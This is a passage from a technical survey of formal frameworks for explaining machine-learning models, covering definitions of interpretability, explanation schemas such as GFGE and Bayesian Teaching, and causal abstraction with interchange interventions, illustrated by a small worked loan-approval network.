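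The patch-matching model is by far the simplest by parameter count, but the network with one hidden layer does better by number of nonlinear operations and is also slightly more accurate. The definition can express this disagreement by treating each counting rule as an observer, but the experiment didn't test whether either count predicts what people understand.

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, define interpretability by whether a user can predict the model. A model $m$ is interpretable to a user with reasoning $h$, under a translation $\tau$, if

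$$\tau(m(x)) = h(\tau(x))$$

for every input $x$. The left side runs the model and translates its output into the user's terms. The right side translates the input and lets the user work out the answer. For the loan model, $\tau$ could combine collateral and guarantor into "has security", and $h$ could be "approve if income and security". The two sides then agree on all eight applicants.

The paper accepts that any function is interpretable in principle, given a suitable $\tau$ and $h$. Without limits on $\tau$, the condition excludes nothing. If $\tau$ turns every input into "an applicant" and every output into "a decision", the two sides always agree. So the paper also requires a sound translation, under which terms keep applying to the same objects. For example, "red" can become the Latin "rubrum" but not "unum", which means "one".

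Correct predictions alone don't show that a translation has the right labels. A user who mixes up the collateral and guarantor fields still predicts every decision correctly, because the model treats the two fields alike. The paper gives a similar example with swapped digits and says that choosing the right translation requires additional information.

Checking every input is also impractical, because 100 black-or-white pixels allow about $10^{30}$ images. The paper proves that a shorter check is possible exactly when a smaller set of concepts keeps all the information relevant to the task and has a sound translation.

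*Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) expands this into four conditions. The user must be able to predict the output, the model must keep only the information the task needs, its concepts must mean what the user's concepts mean, and it must have a form the user can reason with. The last condition depends on the person. A student who can only add up weighted features can't reproduce a model that tests whether exactly one of two features is present, but a researcher who can reason with a bent line can. The loan model would suit the student, because giving two points for income and one each for collateral and a guarantor, then approving at three or more, reproduces every decision.

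Under these conditions, the paper rules out attribution methods because they work on the original inputs and don't guarantee a smaller set of relevant variables. It also rules out decision trees on raw pixels, because pixels aren't human concepts, and sparse autoencoders, because they lack a well-defined structure. The objection to attribution is weaker for the loan model, whose three inputs are already concepts and allow only eight cases. The four conditions describe models, so a method such as LIME can fail to make a model interpretable and still be an explanation method.

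Some researchers hold that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability can exist, because interpretability depends on the user and the task. Barbiero and colleagues reply that three of their four conditions refer to the user. They hypothesise that the four are sufficient but don't prove it, and they are open to adding more. They also list the published version of the 2023 framework among the works that provide no way to verify interpretability or design for it. *The Standard Interpretable Model* (2026) proposes another set of conditions but describes the choice of conditions as an open question.

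## Can one notation also record the question, the evidence and the audience?

People usually want an explanation because they have a particular question, and they may also want to know how far to trust the answer. The attribution formulas cannot record the question. FOIL and ExplAIner can express it, but neither can record who asked it or what assumptions lie behind a numerical answer.

Several frameworks try to describe the whole exchange, including the question, the evidence and the audience. Some are schemas, which are fixed sets of fields to fill in, like the columns of a database. A schema makes a missing entry easy to spot, which a shared vocabulary doesn't. But unlike a formal language, a schema has no rules for deciding when an entry is true or when two entries mean the same thing.

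### From a vocabulary to a syntax

*XAI Handbook* requires the explanandum to be an undisputed fact about the model, such as a parameter, a gradient or the equation of a decision boundary. An explanation method describes such facts, and its output is the explanans. People must then agree on how to read that output. For a heatmap, they need to know which colours mark high values and what a high value implies about the network. Palacio and colleagues give the example of high Shapley values on the pixels of a chicken's beak, which people take to mean that the network detected the beak and associates it with chickens.

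An explanation can therefore be an accurate description and still mislead because of the agreed way to read it. For example, people read the image maps from the medical network MDNet as the network's attention. The maps may show exactly what the network computed, but researchers dispute whether this kind of attention shows what a network relied on.

*XAI Handbook* includes an audience in its definition of explanation, because an explanation has to help a human understand something. If only another program uses the output, Palacio and colleagues count it as part of a verification system. But their comparison of LIME, SHAP and MDNet has no entry for who the reader is or what they asked.

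This framework is a vocabulary. Palacio and colleagues tried it out on those three methods and argued that it accommodates other researchers' lists of what explanations should achieve. The *Terminology & Notation* page of DFKI, the research centre where they worked, has since adopted the terms but changed one of them, interpretation, which it describes as something that happens inside the user. For Palacio and colleagues, interpretation is an assignment of meaning that can be valid even if it doesn't suit a particular user's way of thinking.

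Wormald and colleagues' more ambitious Qi-Framework breaks common explanation methods into parts and abstracts them into a syntax intended to cover both existing and future kinds of explanation. According to the paper's abstract, the syntax defines a kind of explanation by the information it explains, its utility to the people who inspect it, and the methods and information that produce it. A hospital or defence contractor could then write down what it needs to know about a model, rank methods by relevance, and measure whether the chosen method met the need.

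The paper takes programming as its model for such a syntax. A compiler accepts or rejects a program by fixed rules, and two programmers can run the same program and compare the results. The utility of an explanation is harder to determine, because a heatmap that helps a radiologist may be useless to the patient. Someone has to measure utility for each audience and task, and a syntax can only record the result. The abstract also leaves extending and implementing the framework to later work, so a syntax that works like a programming language is still a goal.

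### Five roles for the steps of an explanation

The most detailed schema is Zhong's General Framework for Generating Explanations (GFGE). Palacio and colleagues place interpretation after explanation, but Zhong places it both before and after. An analyst interprets evidence about the system, then selects some of it to tell a recipient, who interprets what the analyst said. Two people may interpret the same display differently, so the recipient may misunderstand even when the analyst has selected and presented the evidence well.

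GFGE starts from a question, which it writes as

$$q = (t, \tau, \kappa, \gamma).$$

Here $t$ is the type of question, such as "why", "why not" or "what if". The target $\tau$ is what the question is about, $\kappa$ is the alternative to compare it with, and $\gamma$ lists any constraints on the answer. The audience $u$ and the context $c$ are also inputs. The context includes assumptions about the domain and what can change.

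Every step of an explanation method then gets one of five roles.

| Role | What belongs there | What belongs elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Data interpretation (ID) | What a feature means, how someone measured it, which changes are feasible | The outcome the user wants, which is part of the question |
| Model interpretation (IM) | Reading a parameter, rule, prototype or circuit that the model actually uses | Fitting a surrogate or computing attributions (PH) |
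| Output interpretation (IO) | Recording what the model returned, including for altered inputs | Searching for an input that gets a desired result (PH) |
| Post-hoc analysis (PH) | Altering inputs, computing attributions, fitting surrogates, testing interventions, searching for candidates | Reading a rule that the model already contains (IM) |
| Aggregation (A) | Selecting, ordering and wording claims for the audience | Any new claim |

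The roles apply to individual operations, so an analyst has to split a method wherever the source of the evidence changes. One method for random forests reads the leaves of the trees (IM), searches the regions they define for a counterfactual (PH), and runs the forest on each candidate (IO). The usual label, "counterfactual method", doesn't show that this one needs access to the model's internals.

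The same output can also come from different roles. A rule such as "deny if the debt exceeds the income" belongs to IM if the model itself uses it. If an analyst got the rule by fitting a small decision tree to the model's answers, it belongs to PH, and the tree may misrepresent the model.

GFGE's ban on new claims in aggregation matters most when a language model writes the final text, because a fluent sentence may contain a reason that no earlier step produced. The analyst must then record that reason as a candidate claim and find evidence for it before sending the sentence to the recipient.

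### Methods as graphs

For a method $f$, the complete description is

$$\Phi(f; q, u, c) = (G_f, r).$$

$G_f$ is a graph whose nodes are operations, each labelled with its role. Arrows run from each operation to the operations that use its evidence. The second part, $r$, is a set of records about the claims.

For LIME, Zhong assigns the conversion of features into a readable form to ID, the original and queried predictions to IO, the altered copies and the linear fit to PH, and the display of the coefficients to A. IM is empty, because LIME doesn't look inside the model. Splitting the method where the evidence changes gives this order:

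$$\text{ID} \to \text{PH (alter the input)} \to \text{IO (run the model)} \to \text{PH (fit)} \to \text{A}.$$

Zhong's SHAP-guided counterfactual comes from a recommender system. A user wants to know why the system recommended item A and what would have led it to recommend item B. The method first computes Shapley values to find the features that mattered most for A. It then searches for changes to those features that would produce B, and runs the recommender on the candidates:

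$$\text{PH (Shapley values)} \to \text{PH (search)} \to \text{IO (run the model)} \to \text{A}.$$

ID also feeds into the search, because someone has to decide which features of the user or the item could change. Aggregation combines the two results into one answer, which names the features that favoured A and the changes that would lead to B. The graph shows both parts of the method and that the attribution guides the search. A taxonomy that allows only one label, "attribution" or "counterfactual", leaves out the other part.

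The graph is less natural for a search that uses the model's answer to one candidate to choose the next. Evidence then flows from PH to IO and back many times. Zhong requires an order for the dependencies, so an analyst must either draw a node for every round or hide the loop inside a single node.

### What a record holds for the loan applicant

Each record has seven fields: the claim, its source, the operation that produced it, any earlier records it relies on, its scope, its assumptions and its limitations.

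Suppose the approved loan applicant, who has income, collateral and a guarantor, asks whether the bank would still approve the loan if the guarantor withdrew. The question type is "what if", the target is the decision on this applicant, and the alternative is the same application without a guarantor. The constraint is that income and collateral stay the same.

| Field | Shapley values | Direct check |
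|---|---|---|
| Source | Model outputs for all eight possible applicants | Model output for $(1,1,0)$ |
| Operation | PH: average each feature's added contribution | IO: run the model |
| Claim | Income, collateral and guarantor contribute $(\tfrac23,\tfrac16,\tfrac16)$ | The bank would still approve |
| Earlier records | The eight outputs | None |
| Scope | This applicant compared with one who has nothing | This applicant without the guarantor |
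| Assumptions | A missing feature counts as 0 | Income and collateral don't change |
| Limitations | Doesn't give the effect of losing one feature | Doesn't cover losing the collateral as well |

The record shows that the three Shapley values were computed to answer a different question from the applicant's, so aggregation should select the direct check and return the answer "Yes, as long as you keep your income and collateral." Without the record, the Shapley values would suggest that losing the guarantor would hurt the application.

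The assumptions field also reveals a problem that no calculation on this model would show. If the guarantor owns the house that serves as collateral, the applicant may lose the guarantor and the collateral at once, and the bank would then reject the loan. Only someone who knows what the fields on the application form mean would notice this, so GFGE gives the meaning of the data its own role.

But a record can have every field filled in and still be false, as it would be if the analyst had mistakenly entered "the bank would reject" as the claim. GFGE checks whether a claim has a source and an operation, but people have to rerun the operation to find out whether the claim is true. The entries are also ordinary text, so if one analyst writes "a missing feature counts as 0" and another writes "all-zero baseline", the schema has no way to identify these as the same assumption. Zhong notes that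 the role labels aren't a formal type system that could check whether operations fit together.

The roles alone give only a coarse separation of methods. Zhong's table of method families puts SHAP, Integrated Gradients, DeepLIFT, LRP and Grad-CAM in one row because PH computes the contributions in all of them. An analyst can record how they differ in the assumptions field, but only if the analyst already knows which differences matter.

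### An audit by one person

Zhong compared GFGE with two existing schemes by using each of them to describe the same three recent methods. Schwalbe and Finzel's taxonomy classifies methods by their traits, while a roadmap by Wang and colleagues matches methods to the people who need them at each stage of a system's life.

| Method | What GFGE records | What remains unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| CBM-zero, which translates a trained model into one that uses concepts | PH builds the translation, IM then reads how concepts lead to outputs, and IO records whether predictions stay the same | What the concepts mean, and who the explanation is for |
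| ReCalX, which corrects a model's probabilities on altered inputs | IO records scores on altered inputs, and PH checks and adjusts them before recomputing the explanation | The final account and its audience |
| FaithLM, which tests and revises explanations written by a language model | IO records the written reasons, PH intervenes to test them, and A words the supported claims | Whether recipients understand the result |

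CBM-zero is the most informative case because its roles come in an unusual order. Someone has to build the concept-based model before an analyst can read it, so PH comes before IM. It also matters which model the explanation is about, because the converted model uses the concepts to predict, whereas for the original network they are the analyst's addition. The taxonomy can label the method concept-based without requiring anyone to state which model they are describing.

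Zhong acknowledges that someone could extend the other frameworks to hold the same information. In the audit, a single coder went through three hand-picked methods once, with no measure of agreement and no user study. Zhong proposes a better test: researchers would fix the coding rules in advance, select unfamiliar methods by a declared procedure, and have at least two people code them independently. Low agreement would count against the coding rules, and methods with operations that fit no role would count against the framework's scope.

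Coders might disagree about TreeSHAP, a fast way to compute Shapley values for decision trees. The rules assign attribution calculations to PH even if access to the model's internals speeds them up. But Zhong's description of TreeSHAP also includes an IM step that records the tree structure, so a second coder could reasonably draw either one node or two.

GFGE's standard of completeness is also weak because the user decides which claims a question requires. The framework counts a procedure as covered when every required claim has a source and an operation, so a user who requires few claims could declare almost any explanation complete. Zhong accepts that the framework has no independent criterion for completeness.

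### Treating the audience as part of the mathematics

In GFGE, the audience affects only the aggregation step, and the evidence is fixed for a given question and context. This is hard to reconcile with one of Zhong's own examples, CHiRPE, a workflow that groups findings into symptom domains for clinicians. The grouping is part of data interpretation, so the choice of audience has already affected the evidence.

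Yang, Folke and Shafto (2021), in *Abstraction, Validation, and Generalization for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, put the audience at the centre. Their framework, Bayesian Teaching, treats an explanation as an attempt to change someone's beliefs about an AI system. It has four components:

- the target inference $\Theta$, which is what the user should come to believe;
- the explanation $x$, such as a heatmap or a set of training images;
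- the learner model $P_L(\Theta \mid x)$, which gives the probability that the user reaches $\Theta$ after seeing $x$;
- the teacher model $P_T(x \mid \Theta)$, which selects the explanation.

One equation connects them:

$$P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x'} P_L(\Theta \mid x')\,P(x')}.$$

The sum runs over all the explanations under consideration. The term $P(x)$ can favour simpler explanations, for example by giving a shallow decision tree a higher probability than a deep one.

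For example, suppose a heat alarm sounds at or above a threshold of 10, 20 or 30 degrees. The true threshold is 10, but the user initially thinks all three are equally likely. The explainer can show the user one case in which the alarm sounds, and has no prior preference among such cases.

| Case shown | User's belief that the threshold is 10 | Probability of choosing this case |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm sounds at 10 | 1 | $\tfrac{6}{11}$ |
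| Alarm sounds at 20 | $\tfrac12$ | $\tfrac{3}{11}$ |
| Alarm sounds at 30 | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac{2}{11}$ |

Now suppose the user assumes that people always show the lowest temperature that sets off the alarm. The case at 20 degrees then convinces the user that the threshold is 20, so its probability in the last column drops to zero. The alarm hasn't changed and the statement about it is still true, but the statement is now a bad explanation for this user.

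Yang and colleagues fit six existing methods into the four components. For LIME, the target is the model's decision boundary near one input, the explanation is a list of linear weights, and the learner model measures how well the boundary implied by those weights matches the real one. The teacher picks the weights that match best. For SHAP, the target is to match the model's prediction exactly, and the constraints leave the teacher only one solution.

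RISE is a more interesting case because the teacher takes an average. The explanation is a mask that hides part of an image, and $P_L$ is the probability that the network assigns to the predicted class when it sees the masked image. The average mask under $P_T$ is

$$\sum_x x\,P_T(x \mid \Theta) = \frac{\sum_x x\,P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}{\sum_{x} P_L(\Theta \mid x)\,P(x)}.$$

If every pixel has the same chance of staying visible, this equals the RISE heatmap up to a constant factor. So here the framework is a formula with slots that reproduces the method's calculation.

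It does so, however, by using the network as the learner. Yang and colleagues describe the learner model as a model of the human user, but no one expects a person to respond to a masked image with the same probabilities as the network. In LIME and SHAP, the "learner" is a measure of how well a linear model fits. These methods fill the audience's place in the equation with something that doesn't describe an audience. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this gap and argue that researchers should state the learner model explicitly so that they can test it on people.

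Testing the parts instead of every combination could save work. Yang and colleagues' table lists five targets, four forms of explanation and five learner models. These 14 parts allow 100 combinations in theory, but some are impossible because a target such as the model's latent variables restricts the learner to models of the same form. One new combination would use a soft decision tree, which weights its branches by probability, to match the boundary that LIME targets.

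The saving depends on whether a part that works in one combination also works in others. To check this, Yang and colleagues suggest asking people to predict a classifier's answers for several images after seeing two, three or four examples per image. If the same images are hardest regardless of the number of examples, researchers can test the target separately from the explanation; otherwise, they have to test the two together. Yang and colleagues did not run such a study, and they leave the validity of the new combinations to future research.

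Researchers who use the framework must also choose what users should learn. An auditor who already knows the right answers needs to predict what the system will do, including its mistakes. A doctor who works with the system may interpret a particular image less accurately than it does, and also needs help reaching the right diagnosis. A user study that measures one of these abilities provides little evidence about the other.

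In *Machine learning models explanations as interpretations of evidence*, Rizzo and colleagues (2025) describe the audience without a probability model. They distinguish evidence about a model, such as its attention weights, from the interpretation of that evidence and from the interface that presents it. They judge the interface by whether users can understand its answer, how deeply it covers the parts of the computation that matter most, and how much of the whole model it covers.

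The evidence limits both depth and coverage. Attention weights describe only some steps of a network's computation, so no display of them can explain the rest. The full set of parameters has no such limit, but almost no one could understand it. Rizzo and colleagues call coverage "completeness", which is different from the completeness of attributions that add up to the prediction. Their preprint, *A Theoretical Framework for AI Models Explainability with Application in Biomedicine* (2022), defined completeness as the accuracy with which the interface describes the model's overall workings, while the 2025 version refers to the extent of the description. An interface that described the whole model inaccurately could do well only under the later wording. Their account provides a vocabulary for stating this difference but no way to compute either quantity.

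### Records that software can reason about

The Explanation Ontology is the only framework here written in an established formal language, OWL, which uses logic to describe categories and the relations between them. Its developers reviewed work in computer science, philosophy and the social sciences and identified nine types of explanation, including case-based and contextual ones. Tetherless World's *Catalog of Explanation Types* adds six more from another paper. For each type, the catalogue gives a typical question, usually from medicine, and states what the explanation needs as an OWL restriction.

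A simplified restriction, with names chosen only for illustration, might be

$$\text{CaseBased} \equiv \text{Explanation} \sqcap \exists\,\text{uses}.\text{PastCase}.$$

It defines a case-based explanation as any explanation that uses at least one past case. If a record links an explanation to a patient the hospital treated last year and lists that patient as a past case, standard software can deduce that the explanation is case-based. No one has to assign the label by hand, and two people who enter the same facts get the same classification.

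OWL is less suited to finding gaps because it treats missing information as unknown. If a record lists no past case, the software doesn't infer that there was none. GFGE requires the analyst to mark a missing source as unresolved. To do the same with OWL data, developers would need to add a check for empty fields.

The software's deductions are also about the description of an explanation, whereas $\mathrm{AllPos}$ in ExplAIner is about the model's predictions. If someone records that a diagnosis relied on last year's patient, the software can use OWL to classify the explanation, but it can't determine whether the model would have given a different diagnosis without that patient in its training data.

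MetaExplainer, a system from Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, uses explanation types to produce answers. It converts a user's question into components that a program can process, selects and runs suitable explanation methods, then combines their results using templates for the relevant explanation type. It uses language models among other tools, and developers can add new methods, explanation types and kinds of data.

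An error in the first step can make a correct calculation useless. If a doctor asks whether quitting smoking would lower a patient's predicted risk, and the system treats this as a question about why the risk is high, it may return accurate attributions that don't answer the doctor's question. MetaExplainer records the intermediate outputs from every stage, so the doctor could check how the system interpreted the question before relying on the answer.

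## Is there a common language for methods that look inside a network?

Two networks can make the same decision about every applicant and still work differently inside, and FOIL and ExplAIner cannot express that difference. Mechanistic interpretability has many methods for studying the inside of a network. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) sets out to describe them in one language, based on the mathematics of cause and effect.

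A network's weights already give a complete causal account of it, but that account is far too large for anyone to understand. A common language therefore has to define when a simpler algorithm faithfully describes the network.

### Two models and a map between them

A causal model is a set of variables, each with a mechanism that computes its value from other variables. An intervention overrides a mechanism, for example by fixing a variable at 1. A neural network is a causal model whose variables are its neurons, and an algorithm is a causal model with far fewer variables.

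An alignment connects the two. It gives each variable of the algorithm its own group of neurons and translates the group's activations into a value of that variable. The groups can't overlap, but some neurons may belong to none of them. Write $\tau$ for the translation of states and $\omega$ for the translation of interventions. The algorithm $H$ is an abstraction of the network $N$ if

$$\tau(N_i) = H_{\omega(i)}$$

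for every intervention $i$ that $\omega$ can translate, where $N_i$ is the state of the network after the intervention. In other words, intervening on the network and then translating must give the same result as translating the intervention and applying it to the algorithm.

For the loan rule, take an algorithm with one intermediate variable, $S$ for security. It first computes $S$ = "collateral or guarantor" and then approves if the applicant has income and $S=1$. A network with two hidden units can make the same decisions:

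$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c), \quad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(b+c-1), \quad y = \mathrm{ReLU}(a + h_1 - h_2 - 1).$$

We align $S$ with both hidden units.

| Applicant has | $(h_1,h_2)$ | $S$ |
|---|---|---|
| Neither collateral nor guarantor | $(0,0)$ | 0 |
| One of them | $(1,0)$ | 1 |
| Both | $(2,1)$ | 1 |

The standard test, an interchange intervention, runs the network on one input (the base) but gives some neurons the values they have for another input (the source). Suppose the base is $(1,0,0)$, an applicant the bank rejects, and the source is $(0,1,1)$. With the hidden units set to $(2,1)$, the output is $\mathrm{ReLU}(1+2-1-1)=1$, so the network approves. The algorithm takes income from the base and security from the source, so it also approves.

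The two models agree on all 64 pairs of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of pairs on which they agree, is 100%. If we align $S$ with $h_1$ alone and count any positive output as an approval, the models disagree on 10 pairs and the IIA falls to 84%. For example, moving $h_1=1$ from $(1,1,0)$ into a run on $(1,1,1)$ makes the network reject, although both applicants have security.

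The test can also reject a different algorithm that makes the same eight decisions and so can't be told apart from the first by inputs and outputs alone. Suppose the bank checks "income and collateral", then "income and guarantor", and approves if either check succeeds. With the base $(0,0,0)$ and the source $(1,1,1)$, moving both hidden units gives both checks the value 1 under this algorithm, so it approves. The network outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+2-1-1)=0$, because its output still depends on the base applicant's income, which is 0.

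Geiger and colleagues use a larger example. Given two pairs of shapes, the task is to answer "true" if both pairs match or neither does, and "false" otherwise. They built a network by hand that checks each pair separately and then compares the results. With three shapes there are 81 possible inputs, which gives 6,561 combinations of base and source for each intermediate variable and 531,441 for both at once. They confirmed in code that the network and the algorithm agree.

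### Variables spread across neurons

In trained networks, one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts, and one concept is often spread over many neurons, so it may not be possible to assign each concept its own separate group of neurons. Geiger and colleagues give a small example in which two hidden units store two yes-or-no values along axes tilted by 20 degrees. Neither unit equals either value, but rotating the coordinates back recovers both.

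They therefore allow a reversible change of coordinates before the alignment. Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns a rotation by gradient descent, adjusting it until interchange interventions in the new coordinates change the network's output as the algorithm predicts. DAS is now used on large language models. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), which concludes that Llama uses base-10 addition to reason about cyclic concepts, describes DAS as a way to place an abstract variable in a small subspace of an activation vector.

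### Writing the methods in this language

Activation patching copies activations from one run into another, so it is an interchange intervention under a different name. Some researchers also use "activation patching" for setting neurons to zero, but Geiger and colleagues propose reserving the term for copying.

Causal mediation analysis asks how much of an effect passes through a chosen set of neurons. Write $y(x)$ for the output on input $x$, $h(x)$ for the chosen neurons' values, and $y(x; h)$ for the output when those neurons are fixed at $h$. For a change from $x$ to $x'$, the effects are

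$$\begin{aligned}
\text{total} &= y(x') - y(x),\\
\text{direct} &= y(x') - y\big(x;\, h(x')\big),\\
\text{indirect} &= y(x') - y\big(x';\, h(x)\big).
\end{aligned}$$

The last two lines each contain an interchange intervention. If the applicant changes from $(1,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, the total effect is 1, the direct effect is 0 and the indirect effect is 1, so the whole change passes through the hidden units. The corresponding high-level model is a chain of three variables, in which the input affects the output only through the middle neurons. Geiger and colleagues point out that in such a chain the indirect effect equals the total effect.

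The reverse doesn't follow. For the change from $(0,0,0)$ to $(1,1,1)$, the total and indirect effects are both 1, but income still reaches the output without passing through the hidden units. The direct effect is also 1, because approval needs both income and security. Leave-one-out double counts in the same way when it gives every member of an interaction full credit.

Circuit analysis looks for a small part of a network that is enough for some behaviour. It cuts every connection outside the proposed circuit, often by replacing the missing values with zeros or averages. In causal abstraction, the high-level model has an input $X$, an output $Y$ and a switch $Z$, which is 1 when the connections are cut. Its mechanism for the output is

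$$Y = \begin{cases} \text{the network's output on } X & \text{if } Z=0,\\ \text{the behaviour the circuit should keep} & \text{if } Z=1. \end{cases}$$

Suppose the proposed circuit for the loan network leaves out $h_2$. The abstraction is exact if the behaviour covers only the six applicants with at most one form of security, because $h_2$ is 0 for all of them. If the behaviour covers every applicant, the abstraction fails on $(0,1,1)$, where the network without $h_2$ outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(0+2-1)=1$ and approves an applicant who has no income.

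Sparse autoencoders fit less exactly. If their features reproduced the original activations perfectly, they would be a reversible change of coordinates, like the rotation in DAS. In practice the reproduction is never perfect, so Geiger and colleagues treat sparse autoencoders as approximate.

Steering adds a vector to a network's activations to change its behaviour in a chosen way. In the loan network, adding 5 to $h_1$ makes the bank approve everyone, including $(0,0,0)$. No applicant produces the hidden state $(5,0)$ without steering, so the alignment gives it no value of $S$. One can still define $\omega$ on steering interventions and describe their effects exactly, but Geiger and colleagues warn that such an analysis may show how to control a network without showing how it reasons.

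They also include methods from earlier sections. If Integrated Gradients is applied to hidden units with another input's activations as the baseline, completeness makes the attributions add up to the difference between the original and patched outputs. LIME becomes a comparison between two models with only an input and an output, which is correct but uses none of the machinery for intermediate variables. The same is partly true of circuit analysis, since the switch $Z$ records only that connections were cut, not what those connections computed. The language covers all these methods, but how informative a description is about the network depends on how much structure the high-level model has.

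### What if the map does the work?

DAS allows only rotations, but the definition of an abstraction doesn't. Geiger and colleagues deliberately left the change of coordinates open, because they thought it too restrictive to assume that networks store concepts along straight directions. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this freedom can make the definition empty. Any algorithm for a task is an abstraction of any network that meets five conditions:

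1. The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
2. No layer loses information, so different inputs always produce different activations.
3. At every layer, some activations lead to each possible output, with no tie for first place.
4. The algorithm's steps fit into the network's layers in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

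The interventions must also use values that come from actual inputs, as interchange interventions do.

The proof relies on the states that interventions create. After an interchange, the new coordinates contain a mixture of two runs, which the network might never produce by itself. The map back to neurons can therefore send this mixture to any activations that produce the output the algorithm requires, so in effect the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. Each mixture can always have its own activations, because there are only countably many mixtures but uncountably many activations for each output.

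These conditions are fairly mild for large networks. Sutter and colleagues proved that a transformer with random weights almost surely satisfies the second condition if it computes with unlimited precision. The loan network doesn't satisfy it, because its hidden units can be in the same state for an applicant with only collateral and an applicant with only a guarantor.

#### Two algorithms for a loan-like rule

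Proving that a suitable map exists doesn't show that researchers would find it by training, so Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds of map: no change of coordinates, a linear map as in DAS, and a reversible neural network.

One of their tasks has the same logical form as the loan rule. Each condition is that two vectors are equal, and one condition must hold along with at least one of the other two. They trained one network to compute the "or" first, like the security algorithm, and another to compute the two joint checks first, so they knew which algorithm each network used.

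With a linear map, IIA correctly showed which algorithm each network used. Both networks had perfect IIA for their own algorithm. For the other algorithm, IIA was about 65% in the network trained on the "or" and about 75% in the network trained on the joint checks. With the neural network as the map, these differences almost disappeared, so an analyst would have concluded that each network used both algorithms.

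#### Networks that can't do the task

The theorem assumes that the network solves the task, but the experiments also included networks with random weights. On the task of comparing two pairs, these networks reached more than 80% IIA under the most complex maps.

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models from the Pythia family, with 31 million to 410 million parameters. Given text such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the first or the second name appears again. Only the two larger models learned the task, but a nonlinear map gave perfect IIA for randomly initialised models of every size. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but an eight-layer map gave nearly perfect IIA throughout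 training. The linear map's IIA rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

The results don't show that every algorithm fits in practice. One candidate algorithm for comparing pairs copies the first object and does everything else in one step. Its IIA stayed around 50% under all three kinds of map. Sutter and colleagues found signs that the information was present and attributed the low score to the limited capacity of their map. In another test, with five training runs of the largest Pythia model, they failed to align one trained model that solved the task, perhaps because they hadn't tuned the training of the map.

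#### Ways to restrict the map

Testing a map on new inputs can help show whether it has only memorised its training data. When Sutter and colleagues used entirely different names for training and testing, the nonlinear map failed on the random model but still worked perfectly on the trained one, which suggests that the random model's map had memorised facts about particular names. However, the maps for random networks in the simpler tasks also worked on new inputs, so this check depends on how much the test cases differ from the training cases.

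Allowing only linear maps also helps, as the loan-like task shows. But Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that some language models store days of the week on a circle and numbers on a helix, and a linear map may miss variables stored this way. They admit they can't formally justify the intuition that the linear results are closer to the truth. They advise using linear maps where there is reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise weighing a map's accuracy against its complexity.

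Researchers had the same debate about probes, which are small models trained to read a concept from a network's activations. Geiger and colleagues note that an arbitrarily powerful probe measures only how much information the activations contain. Interventions were supposed to avoid this problem by testing whether the network uses the information, but Sutter and colleagues show that they can have the same problem when the map is powerful enough.

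*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) uses no learned maps. It keeps some of the network's activations, replaces the mechanisms of others with simpler ones, and tests the reduced network with interchange interventions. The map is fixed in advance and only selects the kept activations, so it can't contain a lookup table. But the reduced model's variables are still network activations, so someone has to work out what they mean.

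Other work from 2026 keeps causal abstraction and adds to it. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) takes an abstraction as given and works out which changes of representation preserve it. Researchers can use this result to see how far they can re-express a correct abstraction, but not to check whether it was correct in the first place. Researchers usually estimate IIA from a sample of interventions, and Asiaee (2026) addresses the statistics of that estimate in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*. A better estimate wouldn't remove Sutter and colleagues' objection, because their maps can have an IIA of 100% across all possible interventions.

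### Many perfect explanations

Restricting the map doesn't guarantee a single answer either. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studied networks small enough to check every candidate. One had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. An algorithm can compute XOR as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

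They tested two strategies. One first finds a circuit that reproduces the network's behaviour and then interprets its parts. The other starts with an algorithm and searches for neurons that match its variables. Neither gave a unique answer:

- several circuits reproduced the behaviour without error;
- a single circuit had several consistent interpretations;
- several algorithms had an IIA of 100%;
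- a single algorithm matched several different sets of neurons.

For XOR, a search through subsets of neurons tested only two candidate algorithms and found perfect implementations of both, without using an elaborate map. This evidence comes from tiny networks on Boolean tasks, so it doesn't show how common such conflicts are in language models. But language models can't be searched exhaustively, so a researcher who finds one perfect explanation can't know how many others exist.

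Some of this variety is harmless. In the loan network, we could replace $S$ with the number of forms of security, which is 0, 1 or 2. The hidden units match this variable perfectly too, and merging the values 1 and 2 gives back $S$, so the two descriptions differ only in their level of detail. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations that conflict, meaning that they give different algorithms at the same level of detail or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network.

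They leave open whether this is a problem. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network may be satisfied with any explanation that works, while someone who wants to know how it actually reaches its answer needs stricter criteria. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) defines an interpretation of a circuit as an abstraction of it, and points out that every circuit is then an interpretation of itself, though not a useful one. So an interpretation has to be simple to some degree as well as faithful, and the equation for $\tau$ and $\omega$ doesn't require simplicity.

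### Features, training examples and components

Causal abstraction starts from a hypothesis about an algorithm, but many analyses of a network's internals only give each component a score. *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), by Zhang, Han, Bhalla and Lakkaraju, argues that this kind of attribution belongs with attribution to input features and to training examples, because all three use the same techniques.

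| Technique | Input features | Training examples | Components |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | Remove the guarantor | Train without one past loan | Switch off $h_2$ |
| Gradients | Slope of the output for each feature | Gradients of the loss for particular examples | Slopes that estimate the effect of changing a component |
| Linear approximation | Fit outputs to which features are present | Fit outputs to which examples were in the training set | Fit outputs to which components are active |

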